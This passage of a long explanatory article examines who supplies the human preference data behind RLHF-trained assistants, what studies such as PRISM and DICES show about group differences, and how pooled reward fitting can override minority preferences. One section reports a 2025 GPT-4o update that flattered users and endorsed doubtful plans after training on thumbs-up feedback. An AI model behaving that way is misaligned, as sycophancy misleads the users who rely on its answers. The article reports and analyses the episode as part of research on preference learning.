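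Meta also filtered the results, leaving out every safety pair in which an annotator had chosen an unsafe response over a safe one, because the team believed that people would prefer the safer response. Of the remaining pairs, 18% had a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, 47% had two safe responses, and 35% had two unsafe ones.

A high rate of agreement may come from a shared preference, or from the developer selecting similar people and training them well. A low rate may come from vague instructions as easily as from differences in values. To tell these causes apart, a developer would need to have comparable people judge the same pairs with and without the guidelines. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the exact effect of instructions and interface design needed more study.

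The choice of prompts also limits what annotators can express. About 80% of the prompts for InstructGPT's reward model came from customers using OpenAI's Playground. For most of the project, those customers came from a waiting list that had begun with OpenAI employees. More than 96% of the data was in English. Only about 1% of the reward model's training prompts asked for a moral judgement, and about 8% asked for opinionated content, so the contractors' political or religious views had few chances to affect a label, though they may have affected how contractors judged tone and caution in responses to the other prompts.

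### Volunteers and users

OpenAssistant was an attempt to build an open dataset without a commercial developer in charge. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 volunteers wrote prompts and replies in 35 languages, rated them and ranked competing replies. Most of the data was in English and Spanish. Volunteers who answered a survey on the project's chat server were about 90% male, with a median age of 26. Although the project was open to everyone, these respondents were more lopsided by sex than OpenAI's contractors. People who volunteer to train a chatbot are unusual in other ways too, and the project did not select participants to correct for this.

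Chatbot Arena, a website started by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, collects preferences from visitors, who type a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast about 240,000 votes, according to Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) in *Chatbot Arena*. About 77% of the conversations were in English. Voters follow no guidelines, and they judge answers to their own questions, which contractors rarely do. In a sample, experts agreed with the voters 72% to 83% of the time. The site does not collect demographic data on its voters, but its founders expected many to be hobbyists and researchers.

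Some people supply preferences without intending to, such as readers who vote on answers on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. Researchers have turned those votes into more than a million preference pairs, and both Anthropic and Meta used such pairs to train their reward models. Meta also added OpenAI's summarisation data and trained its safety reward model on all of Anthropic's harmlessness data. A few American crowdworkers whom Anthropic had picked for their writing therefore helped determine how another company's model behaved.

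Users of a finished product can give feedback on a much larger scale. ChatGPT collects it through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then its main model, trained partly on this feedback. Users quickly noticed that the model flattered them and endorsed doubtful plans, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). OpenAI added that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift. Its standard tests and user trials had looked good. Some expert testers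 had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test specifically for sycophancy.

The optimum derived earlier shows how a new reward can do this without outweighing the old one. In an invented example, the main reward scores a flattering response 1 point below a frank one, while the thumbs reward scores it 0.6 higher. With β at 0.1 and the main reward alone, training divides the odds of the flattering response by *e*<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000. If the developer averages the two rewards, the flattering response is only 0.2 behind, and training divides its odds by *e*<sup>2</sup>, or about 7. The frank response still scores higher, but the odds of the flattering one are about 3,000 times what they would have been under the main reward alone. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the thumbs data from the other changes, so the size of its contribution is unknown.

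A thumbs-up is also a narrower judgment than the one a trained annotator is asked to make. It records how the user felt just after reading the response, before acting on its advice or checking its facts. The users who click are a self-selected minority.

### When a language model supplies the judgement

With AI judges, developers avoid the cost of hiring people and can apply the same instructions to any number of pairs. UltraFeedback, the dataset used in several of the experiments described earlier, has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, written by a range of models. GPT-4 scored every response for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Developers make pairs from these scores by labelling a higher-scoring response as chosen and a lower-scoring one as rejected.

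Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced a related method for harmlessness. The developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution. For each comparison, a language model reads a conversation, two possible responses and one principle drawn at random, then picks the response that better fits the principle. The probabilities it assigns to the two responses serve as the label, so a more confident choice sets a larger target difference in reward. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

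A constitution makes public some of the principles used to judge responses. Chalkidis notes that the one Anthropic published for Claude draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and encourages attention to non-Western perspectives. Written principles are easier to inspect than thousands of unexplained choices by crowdworkers. But the developer still chooses the principles, and the judge still has to interpret them. For example, "Choose the less harmful response" gives the judge little guidance when two responses carry different risks.

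The judge's interpretation comes from its own training, which may include earlier human preferences, so human annotators can indirectly influence a dataset they did not label. Chalkidis found no published information about who GPT-4's annotators were. A developer who trains a model on UltraFeedback therefore passes on the judgement of people whom neither the developer nor the public can identify, mixed with whatever GPT-4 learned from its pretraining text and OpenAI's policies.

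AI judges do not exactly reproduce the preferences of any given group of annotators either. Touvron and colleagues asked GPT-4 to choose the better answer in pairs that Meta's annotators had already judged. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators on 58.6% of the helpfulness pairs and 58.1% of the safety pairs, while Meta's specialised reward models agreed on 63.2% and 64.5%. The reward models had learned from the same annotators, whereas GPT-4 received only a short question without Meta's guidelines.

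Much of the shortfall comes from pairs that annotators found close. Meta's helpfulness model matched annotators' choices on 80.7% of pairs where they had called one response significantly better, but on 54.7% where they had called the difference negligible or were unsure. Touvron and colleagues do not give the same breakdown for GPT-4, so it is unclear how often its choices differed from those of annotators with a strong preference.

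Ratings of politeness and offensiveness give more direct evidence about whose views an AI judge matches. *Sociodemographic Prompting Is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments with LLMs* (Sun, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared nine language models with American raters whose backgrounds were known. On both tasks, most models came closer to the ratings of White participants than to those of Black or Asian participants. Differences between men and women were small. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group did not reliably improve its predictions and sometimes made them worse.

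These raters scored short texts instead of choosing between an assistant's answers, so the result may not carry over fully. Still, it is evidence against treating an AI judge as a neutral average of human opinion. An AI judge's errors are also likely to be consistent, because a single judge applies the same bias to every pair, while the errors of forty contractors with different blind spots may partly cancel out.

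### The documented datasets

The table lists the datasets whose suppliers are at least partly known. The agreement figures are not directly comparable because some measure agreement between annotators and others compare annotators with researchers or experts.

| Data | Who judged | Amount | Agreement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Contractors hired directly; 21 surveyed | About 177,000 comparisons | 73% between researchers | Profile of those who did not reply |
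| InstructGPT, 2022 | About 40 contractors; 19 surveyed | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts | 73% between annotators | Profile of about half the team; the data |
| Anthropic helpful and harmless, 2022 | US crowdworkers, about 20 of them dominant early on | About 162,000 comparisons | 63% with researchers | Who made each choice |
| Llama 2, 2023 | Contractors who passed Meta's tests | About 1.4 million comparisons | Higher on clearly different pairs | Number, country and demographics; the data |
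| OpenAssistant, 2023 | More than 13,500 volunteers | About 460,000 quality ratings | Varies by type of rating | Profile of most volunteers |
| Chatbot Arena, to January 2024 | About 90,000 website users | About 240,000 votes | 72–83% with experts | Demographics |
| UltraFeedback, 2023 | GPT-4 | About 256,000 scored responses | Varies by comparison | Who supplied GPT-4's own preference data |

Anthropic's dataset is public but, like most preference data, it records choices without information about the people who made them. A few research datasets, including PRISM, DICES and Community Alignment, link judgements to such information.

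### The values in one widely used dataset

Anthropic released its comparisons, so other researchers could examine them. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) did this using seven groups of values drawn from journals of philosophy, ethics and the social study of science. Five researchers from India, the United States, Nigeria and Pakistan labelled 6,501 items by hand. They agreed closely on a trial set of 200, scoring 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

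| Main value | Share of 6,501 items |
|---|---|
| Information seeking, for immediate use | 37.0% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.7% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% |

Obi and colleagues then trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to the whole dataset. In a sample of 500 results from the study's three datasets, people judged 84% of the classifier's labels correct. The classifier assigned about two-thirds of Anthropic's data to the two information values and only 1.8% to justice and rights. The share for justice and rights was even smaller in the other two datasets, at 0.04% in OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, which concern answers to factual questions, and 0.17% in a set of instructions answered by GPT-4.

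The results are a more reliable guide to what people talked about than to what annotators preferred, because each label covers the whole exchange, including the user's request. For example, one item counted as information seeking because the user asked where to get a flu vaccination, and almost any response would have received the same label. A low share for justice may therefore mean only that few conversations raised it.

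The classifier found almost no difference between chosen and rejected responses. Wisdom and knowledge made up 33.8% of the chosen side and 33.7% of the rejected side, and justice made up 1.76% of both. This is weak evidence that the annotators' choices favoured no particular values, because the method could hardly have detected a difference. The two sides of a pair share the whole conversation up to the final response, and the classifier processed at most 128 tokens. By Meta's count, the average helpfulness example in this dataset has about 250. If the classifier kept the beginning of each text, as such tools normally do, it often never reached the final response.

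Obi and colleagues also found chosen responses that were plainly bad. When a user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, the chosen response suggested changing the definition of a woman and using a mocking new name. They concluded that developers should audit preference data before training on it. The instructions to annotators help explain such cases, since the less harmful response is chosen even when both are bad. The comparison can be useful for preference training, but the chosen response is dangerous to use for SFT.

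### What developers now disclose

Chalkidis graded the public documents for OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on ten questions about objectives, annotators and data. Only the documents for GPT, Claude and Llama gave detailed answers, mostly in papers published in 2022 and 2023. Later documents gave much less detail, or none.

For GPT-4 and its successors up to GPT-5, released in August 2025, he found no information about how OpenAI hired, selected or prepared annotators. Google wrote that it considered diversity of gender presentation, age and ethnicity in certain data projects for the first Gemini, but did not make clear whether those projects included preference data. The Gemma and Qwen documents do not explain how annotators were hired or selected. Meta's card for Llama 4 mentions data from vendors but does not describe the people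 who produced it.

Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 confirm that people still supply preference data. The documents state that several outside platforms engage and manage workers, whose tasks include selecting preferred outputs and looking for safety problems. They do not give the number of workers, their countries or the guidelines.

Organising the work this way makes it hard for outsiders to trace. AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and TechEquity, a labour advocacy group, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. They describe complex webs of contractors that employ the people who work on large technology companies' models. Journalists have reported since 2023 on similar outsourcing to poorer countries. Developers themselves may know little about the individual workers such contractors employ.

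One reason the profiles from 2022 are a poor guide to current practice is the move to AI feedback. Meta wrote that models generated most of the data used to train Llama 3 after pretraining, and Chalkidis found the same trend in Qwen. The most recent documents in his review do not explain how developers use human preferences, or whether they use them at all. He suggests that companies may also leave this out to protect a commercial advantage, or because they have little new to report about a method that has become routine.

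Developers also want specialists, because a general annotator can judge whether an email is polite but often cannot tell which of two legal analyses or mathematical proofs is right. Companies such as Mercor and Surge AI now recruit lawyers, doctors and programmers to assess such work. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* likewise puts people who label generic data without subject knowledge in a separate category. Specialists should make fewer factual mistakes, but they also have professional norms and are mostly well educated, so relying on them may narrow the range of people whose preferences count. None of the developers that Chalkidis reviewed says what share of its preference data comes from specialists.

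His review does not cover models released after GPT-5. In the documents he examined, the newest demographic profiles of the people who supplied preference data for a commercial assistant are the ones OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2022.

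## Do different groups of people prefer different responses?

The backgrounds of the annotators behind the first assistants matter only if people from other backgrounds would have chosen differently. Most preference datasets cannot show whether they would have, because they do not record who judged each pair and often have only one judgment per pair. Researchers built two public datasets, PRISM and DICES, to find out. In PRISM, people from many countries talk to many models. In DICES, a large and varied group judges the same few hundred conversations.

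### Live conversations with people from 75 countries

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. The British and American samples roughly matched the census by age, gender and ethnicity, and the other participants came from studies in 33 more countries. The full sample still leaned towards White, Western and educated people.

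Participants first described their background and what they wanted from a language model. The researchers then asked them to hold six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something that reflected their values, and two about a subject that divides people where they live. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening prompt. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers stored as a score from 1 to 100. Participants received no guidelines on what makes a good answer.

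Participants largely agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average importance ratings for these qualities were 86 to 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Opinions varied much more on the importance of aligning a model with particular values, which had an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

Background had some influence on what people talked about. Women and non-binary participants raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. Kirk and colleagues found that 11% of the links they tested between background and topic were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. But people with very different backgrounds also asked nearly identical questions. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants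 asked whether God exists.

Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by how often their answers outscored other models' answers. The ranking changed with the people sampled. PaLM 2, a Google model, fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. The ranking also changed with the subject of the conversation. Zephyr 7B did well on controversies but not in unguided conversations, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

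Some of this movement is probably chance. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the scores of the top ten models varied so much that none clearly stood out. At least 600 of the 1,500 participants were in the British and American samples, so each other region had a few hundred at most. A shift of seven ranks in one region is therefore weaker evidence of a regional preference than it seems.

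In another analysis, Kirk and colleagues tested what would happen if a small panel chose one model for everyone. They drew panels from the American sample, picked each panel's highest-rated model, and measured how well it suited other participants. Panels of 10 made poor choices more often than panels of 100. Panels of 100 men chose models that suited the whole sample less well than those chosen by mixed panels of the same size. Panels of 100 White people chose models that suited the whole sample better than those chosen by mixed panels, but suited non-White participants less well.

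Even the most popular model was the favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. Much of the variation in people's favourites could be between individuals rather than groups.

### A hundred raters for every conversation

PRISM participants mostly rated answers to their own questions, which makes it hard to separate a difference in taste from a difference in topic. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by having 123 Americans rate the same 350 conversations. Annotation projects normally use three to five raters per item. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of Asian, Black, Latino and White raters in each of three age groups, and later excluded 19 people for poor work.

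In each conversation, a person tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a single "yes" made their overall rating unsafe. About 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. A safety expert also judged each conversation, and the expert's label differed from the majority's in 34% of cases, nearly always because the expert saw a danger that the majority did not.

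Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, describe a conversation in which a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user returned. 70% of Black raters called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. The gaps by gender and age were smaller. 61% of women and 55% of men called it unsafe, as did 67% of the oldest age group and 55% of the youngest.

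Homan and colleagues chose this conversation to illustrate a difference, and 23 Black and 25 White raters judged it, so the gap of 34 points has a margin of error of about 27 points in either direction. Yet a gap of this size would have a large effect on an ordinary dataset. Suppose five people judge the conversation and the majority decides the label. They will label it unsafe 84% of the time if their views match those of the Black raters, but 25% of the time if they match those of the White raters.

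In a broader test, Homan and colleagues analysed 1,340 conversations rated by 252 people in the United States and India. They used a multilevel model to account for many ratings coming from the same person or concerning the same conversation. Ethnicity and gender together had especially strong effects among South Asian and East Asian women. The severity of the harm affected ratings in every ethnic group, but Indigenous and South Asian raters were particularly sensitive to it. The result for Indigenous raters is tentative because there were only ten of them.

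### Which prompts divide groups?

The clearest differences appear when the content concerns one of the groups. According to Homan and colleagues, Sap and colleagues found that annotators' backgrounds were related to how often they flagged anti-Black posts as offensive, but less closely to their ratings of merely vulgar posts. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Goyal and colleagues in which LGBTQ people tended to find homophobic content more toxic than other annotators did. It also cites Biester and colleagues, who found no significant differences between men and women on four language tasks.

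PRISM and DICES deliberately include many contentious conversations, so they probably show larger differences between groups than an ordinary preference dataset such as InstructGPT's, where moral questions were rare. People have less to disagree about when the request is for a recipe or the name of a capital city, and the PRISM survey suggests that nearly everyone wants correct answers.

### Why group membership predicts so little about one person

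Average differences between groups do not mean that a developer can predict an annotator's judgements from their age, gender and ethnicity. Assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member is called the ecological fallacy. For example, White annotators may be more likely to label African-American English as toxic, but many do not.

Orlikowski and colleagues tested how much demographics help predict annotators' toxicity labels. They trained a model on labels from 5,002 American annotators, giving each annotator a separate output layer that learned from that person's labels. They then added layers shared by people of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they kept these layers but shuffled the annotators among the groups.

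On a scale of 0 to 100 that weights toxic and non-toxic comments equally, predictions for women scored 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with the real groups and 62.4 with shuffled ones. For men, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. No difference for any group was statistically significant.

This was a demanding test of whether demographics help, because the model had already learned from an average of about 17 labels from each person. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) also tested predictions for people the model had never seen. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, with the kind of output layer that reward models use, on 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people. The ratings covered intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and safety (from the DICES data).

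When a model predicted how annotators in its training data would judge new texts, adding their age, gender, race and education improved the predictions slightly. Adding an identification number for each annotator helped much more, and adding both was no better than adding the number alone. For annotators who were not in the training data, adding demographics was almost no better than using the text alone. The small gain for annotators in the training data came mainly from people with a unique combination of attributes, which the model could use to identify them.

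These results are compatible with real differences between groups. The table shows two invented cases with equal-sized groups. The second uses the percentages from the lynching conversation. In both cases, each rater either calls a conversation unsafe or does not.

| Share calling it unsafe | Correct guesses without knowing the group | Correct guesses knowing the group | Variation explained by group |
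|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 40% | 65% | 65% | 1% |
| 36% and 70% | 53% | 67% | 12% |

In the first case, the best guess is that a person will not call the conversation unsafe, whichever group they belong to, even though the ten-point difference is real. In the second case, knowing the group helps, but most of the variation is still within groups.

A difference between groups that is too small to predict individuals' choices can still change a trained model, because preference training depends on the share of annotators who prefer each response. Suppose 56% of one group and 48% of another prefer response A to response B. Group membership explains less than 1% of the variation in choices. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's reward is 0.24 higher than B's for the first group and 0.08 lower for the second. With β at 0.1, training on the first group's choices multiplies the odds of A over B by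 about 11, while training on the second group's choices cuts them by more than half.

The findings against demographic prediction are therefore strong evidence against using a demographic profile to guess what one person wants, or asking a model to answer as a typical group member. They are much weaker evidence that the mix of annotators makes no difference. The 2023 experiment also left out ethnicity and used a broad definition of toxicity. Orlikowski and colleagues expect group information to help more when the content concerns the groups being modelled.

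### Are the recorded choices preferences at all?

The success of identification numbers shows that annotators have regular habits, but those habits don't necessarily reflect their values. For example, one person may give 90 to any competent response, while another gives 90 only to exceptional ones. In PRISM, the qualities people had called important in the survey were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing a response.

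Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many responses in RLHF datasets may not express genuine preferences. They draw on a known problem with opinion polls. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same policy question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. People with no opinion had answered anyway, and researchers call such responses non-attitudes.

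Some answers reflect genuine preferences, which should stay fairly stable when the same person faces an equivalent choice again. Others are constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. These contain some information, but a new wording or context can change them. An answer can also be a measurement artefact, such as a high score from someone who misread the task.

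Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking this by repeating items after a delay, rewording them, reversing the order of the responses, and comparing a person's answers to different questions about the same value. Some variation is harmless. For example, an annotator who chooses A three times out of four may have a weak preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry model can represent. Variation that follows an irrelevant feature, such as the wording, is more dangerous because the reward model can learn that feature.

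Consistency checks cannot detect when annotators understand the question differently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each can still answer consistently. Groups that appear to differ in values may therefore differ only in how they read the instructions.

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues identified 683 pairs of very similar items rated by the same person. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them, or 20%. However, only 65 of these 136 pairs had identical responses, so in the others the person may have liked one answer more. After also requiring that the same model had written both responses, they were left with 44 pairs.

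They classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One participant had scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The cases were selected for inconsistency, so the 57% does not show how common non-attitudes are. The classification also depended partly on whether the researchers thought anyone could care about the content. Every non-attitude involved either a generic exchange or a factual question. Only four cases concerned contested values, so these examples give little direct evidence about the moral judgements that worry Ghafouri and colleagues most.

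Their other dataset, PluriHarms, is more informative. In it, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made essentially the same request in different words, and in 17% of cases a person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help running a nuclear reactor unsafely and 0 to a reworded version. For a pair of harmless questions about bankers' education, this happened in only 5% of cases.

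### What does filtering remove?

Developers could drop inconsistent annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues report that doing so reversed the majority's judgement of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms and moved average ratings by more than 13 points. Both figures need careful interpretation.

They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each annotator and theme:

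$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of a random set of that annotator's ratings}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that ratings within a theme vary as much as randomly chosen ones. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by half that difference, or about 6.6 points.

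It is harder to tell how the 18.6% was calculated. In simulations with five annotators per prompt, the majority label changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of annotators took part, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. The total of 28 would be 18.7% of a set of 150 prompts. If the 18.6% combines the two counts, filtering out inconsistent annotators changed only about 11% of the majority labels. Using a random half of the annotators would also change some close majorities, so some of that 11% may not be due to consistency.

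The ratio may also penalise careful judgement. Suppose one annotator gives 90 to all five prompts about privacy, while another gives 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80 because the requests differ in severity. The first annotator's ratio is zero. The second's is 0.5 if random sets of their ratings have a variance of 900. Severity does differ within themes, as with two PluriHarms prompts about student records that received average ratings of 28 and 51. Annotators with low ratios tended to give higher harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65), perhaps partly because some of them were judging the topic more than the request.

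Filtering by this ratio would therefore remove people who see less harm, whatever their demographic group. It is less clear whether it would also remove some groups more than others. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographics, politics and psychological traits barely predicted the ratio among 97 annotators. They estimated that women's ratios were 0.044 higher than men's, a difference that could easily be chance. But annotators' ratios vary little, with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so if that estimate were exact, dropping the less consistent half would remove roughly 60% of women and 40% of men.

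The quality checks in DICES changed the makeup of the sample. They removed 14 of 61 men but only 5 of 62 women, and 6 of 29 Black raters but none of the 22 Latino raters. The men may have been less careful, since Aroyo and colleagues looked for signs such as suspiciously fast work and identical answers throughout. Homan and colleagues also list an unusually high rate of disagreement with other raters as a warning sign. They checked flagged raters by hand before excluding them. Automatically excluding raters who often disagree with others could remove people for holding a minority view.

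Comparing annotators with their own earlier answers avoids this problem, but it does not prove that filtering helps. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model.

### How many annotators, and which ones?

Aroyo and colleagues do not settle on an ideal number of raters per conversation, which depends on what the developer wants to know. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 30-point gap between two groups on one conversation, a developer needs about 40 people from each group. For a 10-point gap, the developer needs about 390 from each. DICES can therefore detect only very large gaps on single conversations, though it can measure average differences across many conversations more precisely. D3, a cross-regional dataset that *GRASP* (2023) analyses alongside DICES, aimed for about 450 raters per region.

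Few developers could afford hundreds of judgements for every pair of responses. They could use a few careful annotators for routine requests and save large panels for a sample of prompts about identity, politics, religion or harm. PRISM suggests that 100 people is a reasonable minimum for choosing between whole models, although more are needed when the models rank closely.

For a fixed number of judgements, it is usually better to recruit more people than to collect more judgements from each person. If annotators' average ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average for a group of 20 has a standard error of 2.2 points, no matter how many items each person rates. With 1,000 annotators, it is 0.3 points. Early in Anthropic's project, about 20 people supplied most of the comparisons.

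The best mix of people also depends on the purpose. A sample that matches the population can be used to estimate the public's average preference, but a sample of 100 will include only ten members of a group that makes up 10% of the population. To find out whether that group differs, a developer needs to recruit extra members and then reduce their weight when calculating the overall average. Orlikowski and colleagues cite work by Jiang and colleagues in which attitudes related to the task mattered more than demographics, so recruiting people with different political or religious views may add more variety than balancing age and gender alone.

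Developers can repeat some items to learn how stable each person's answers are. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Twenty repeats give only a rough estimate. An annotator who would give the same answer 80% of the time in the long run will usually score between 65% and 95%, so a low score is a better reason to collect more repeats than to remove that person's data.

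## What happens to disagreement when judgements are pooled into one reward?

The standard method fits a single reward to all the annotators' judgements and treats disagreement as noise around a shared set of preferences, however carefully the developer chooses the annotators.

Suppose annotators choose response A over response B in 65% of comparisons. This could happen because every annotator chooses A 65% of the time, or because 65% of annotators always choose A and the rest always choose B. If each person judges the pair once, both cases produce the same data and the same difference in reward, log(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. But in the second case, A is the wrong response for 35% of the annotators.

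### How the sample can reverse the result

Now suppose group 1 chooses A 70% of the time and group 2 chooses it 20% of the time. If 90% of the annotators belong to group 1, A wins 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 65%, of comparisons. In a population split evenly between the groups, it wins only 45%.

The table uses the exact solution derived earlier to show how often the trained model gives A if it starts out equally likely to give either response.

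| β | Annotators 90% group 1 | Annotators split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 45.0% |
| 0.5 | 77.5% | 40.1% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 11.9% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 1.8% |

With β at 0.1, a model trained on the first sample almost always gives A, even though users from the evenly split population would choose B 55% of the time. The model's more frequent answer changes from B to A when group 1's share of the annotators passes 60%. Increasing that share from 55% to 65% raises how often the model gives A from 27% to 73%. A sample's makeup can shift by several points by accident, as the share of men in DICES did after its quality checks.

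### Preference collapse

The table also shows that optimisation turns a modest majority into near-uniform behaviour. Xiao and colleagues (2024) call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the trained model virtually ignores the minority's preferences. Adding more annotators would not prevent this, because it happens even when the reward model has learned the 65% exactly.

With β at 1, the trained model reproduces the annotators' split only if the starting model gives both responses equally often. If the starting model gives A only 10% of the time, training raises this to 17%, because the penalty still pulls the model towards its reference. Xiao and colleagues propose a penalty that favours varied output and does not depend on the starting model. If the developer maximises the average reward plus the entropy of the policy (a measure of how spread out its responses are), the optimum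 gives each response a probability proportional to *e*<sup>*r*</sup>, which for two responses is exactly the Bradley-Terry share.

Matching the split among annotators is not always better than collapsing to the majority answer. If 65% of annotators recognise the correct date of a battle and 35% choose a wrong one, a model that matches the split gives a wrong date 35% of the time. On a question of values, it gives each user a view drawn at random, which may not be their own. Collapse is harmless when the disagreement is noise, but the reward does not show whether it is.

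### Disagreements that one reward cannot represent

With a single reward, how often people prefer one option to another also depends on their other comparisons. Zhang and Ranganath point out that if people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, Bradley-Terry requires them to prefer A to C about 78% of the time. A population with mixed preferences may prefer A to C at a different rate.

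If three groups of equal size rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Bradley-Terry would predict from the first two figures that 80% prefer A to C, but only a third do. The best fit gives all three responses the same reward, as it would if everyone were indifferent between them.

### The voting rule inside preference learning

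What the fitted reward does in general has an exact description. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was. They prove that with hidden context, the learned reward ranks responses by their Borda count, named after an old voting rule. For *m* responses, it is

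$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{b} P(a \succ b)$$

which is the average share of people who prefer *a* to each of the possible responses. (A response compared with itself counts as a half.)

The reason is short. Where the loss is lowest, the fitted rewards predict the right total number of wins for each response:

$$\sum_{b} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b} P(a \succ b)$$

The left side rises with *r*(*a*), so a response with more wins must have a higher reward. The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give each response any score.

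The Borda count follows the majority when there are two responses, but may not when there are three. Suppose 60% of annotators rank the responses A-B-C and 40% rank them B-C-A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, for an average of 70%. B therefore gets the higher reward, although most annotators prefer A. If β is 0.1 and the starting model gives each response equally often, the trained model gives B about 21 times as often as A. If C had been left out of the comparisons, the trained model would give A about 58 times as often as B.

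Everyone ranks C below B, yet including C decides whether A or B wins. Developers usually take the responses being compared from the SFT model, so that model can affect which group of annotators gets its way. B may be the fairer result, because nobody ranks it last.

The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who favour A pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40% and C's rises to 50%, so A wins.

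### Strong and weak preferences

A comparison does not record how much the choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. But the low-income users need this information badly.

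Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers utility by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 20 points for the other 20%. Mentioning it then raises average utility by 3.2 points. But if everyone chooses the response they prefer, the version without the grant wins 80% of comparisons. If the starting model is equally likely to give either response and β is 0.1, training leaves the odds at about a million to one against mentioning the grant.

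The Borda count can be written as an average across people that uses a response's percentile in each person's ranking of all the responses, instead of that person's utility for it. When a person's utilities follow a bell curve, using percentiles shrinks the extremes. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this is sometimes desirable, since a model that catered to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

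They also prove that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. The Pell Grant case does not meet this condition, because opinions differ far more about one response than about the other. No deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

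Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a test with artificial data in which each response had a number between 0 and 1. Responses below 0.8 were worth their number to everyone. Responses at or above 0.8 were worth twice their number to half the people and nothing to the rest, which still averages to their number, so they had the highest average utility. These utilities give them Borda counts between about 0.45 and 0.55, well below the 0.9 of the best uncontroversial response. The fitted rewards followed the Borda count closely and departed from average utility.

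### Learning a spread instead of one score

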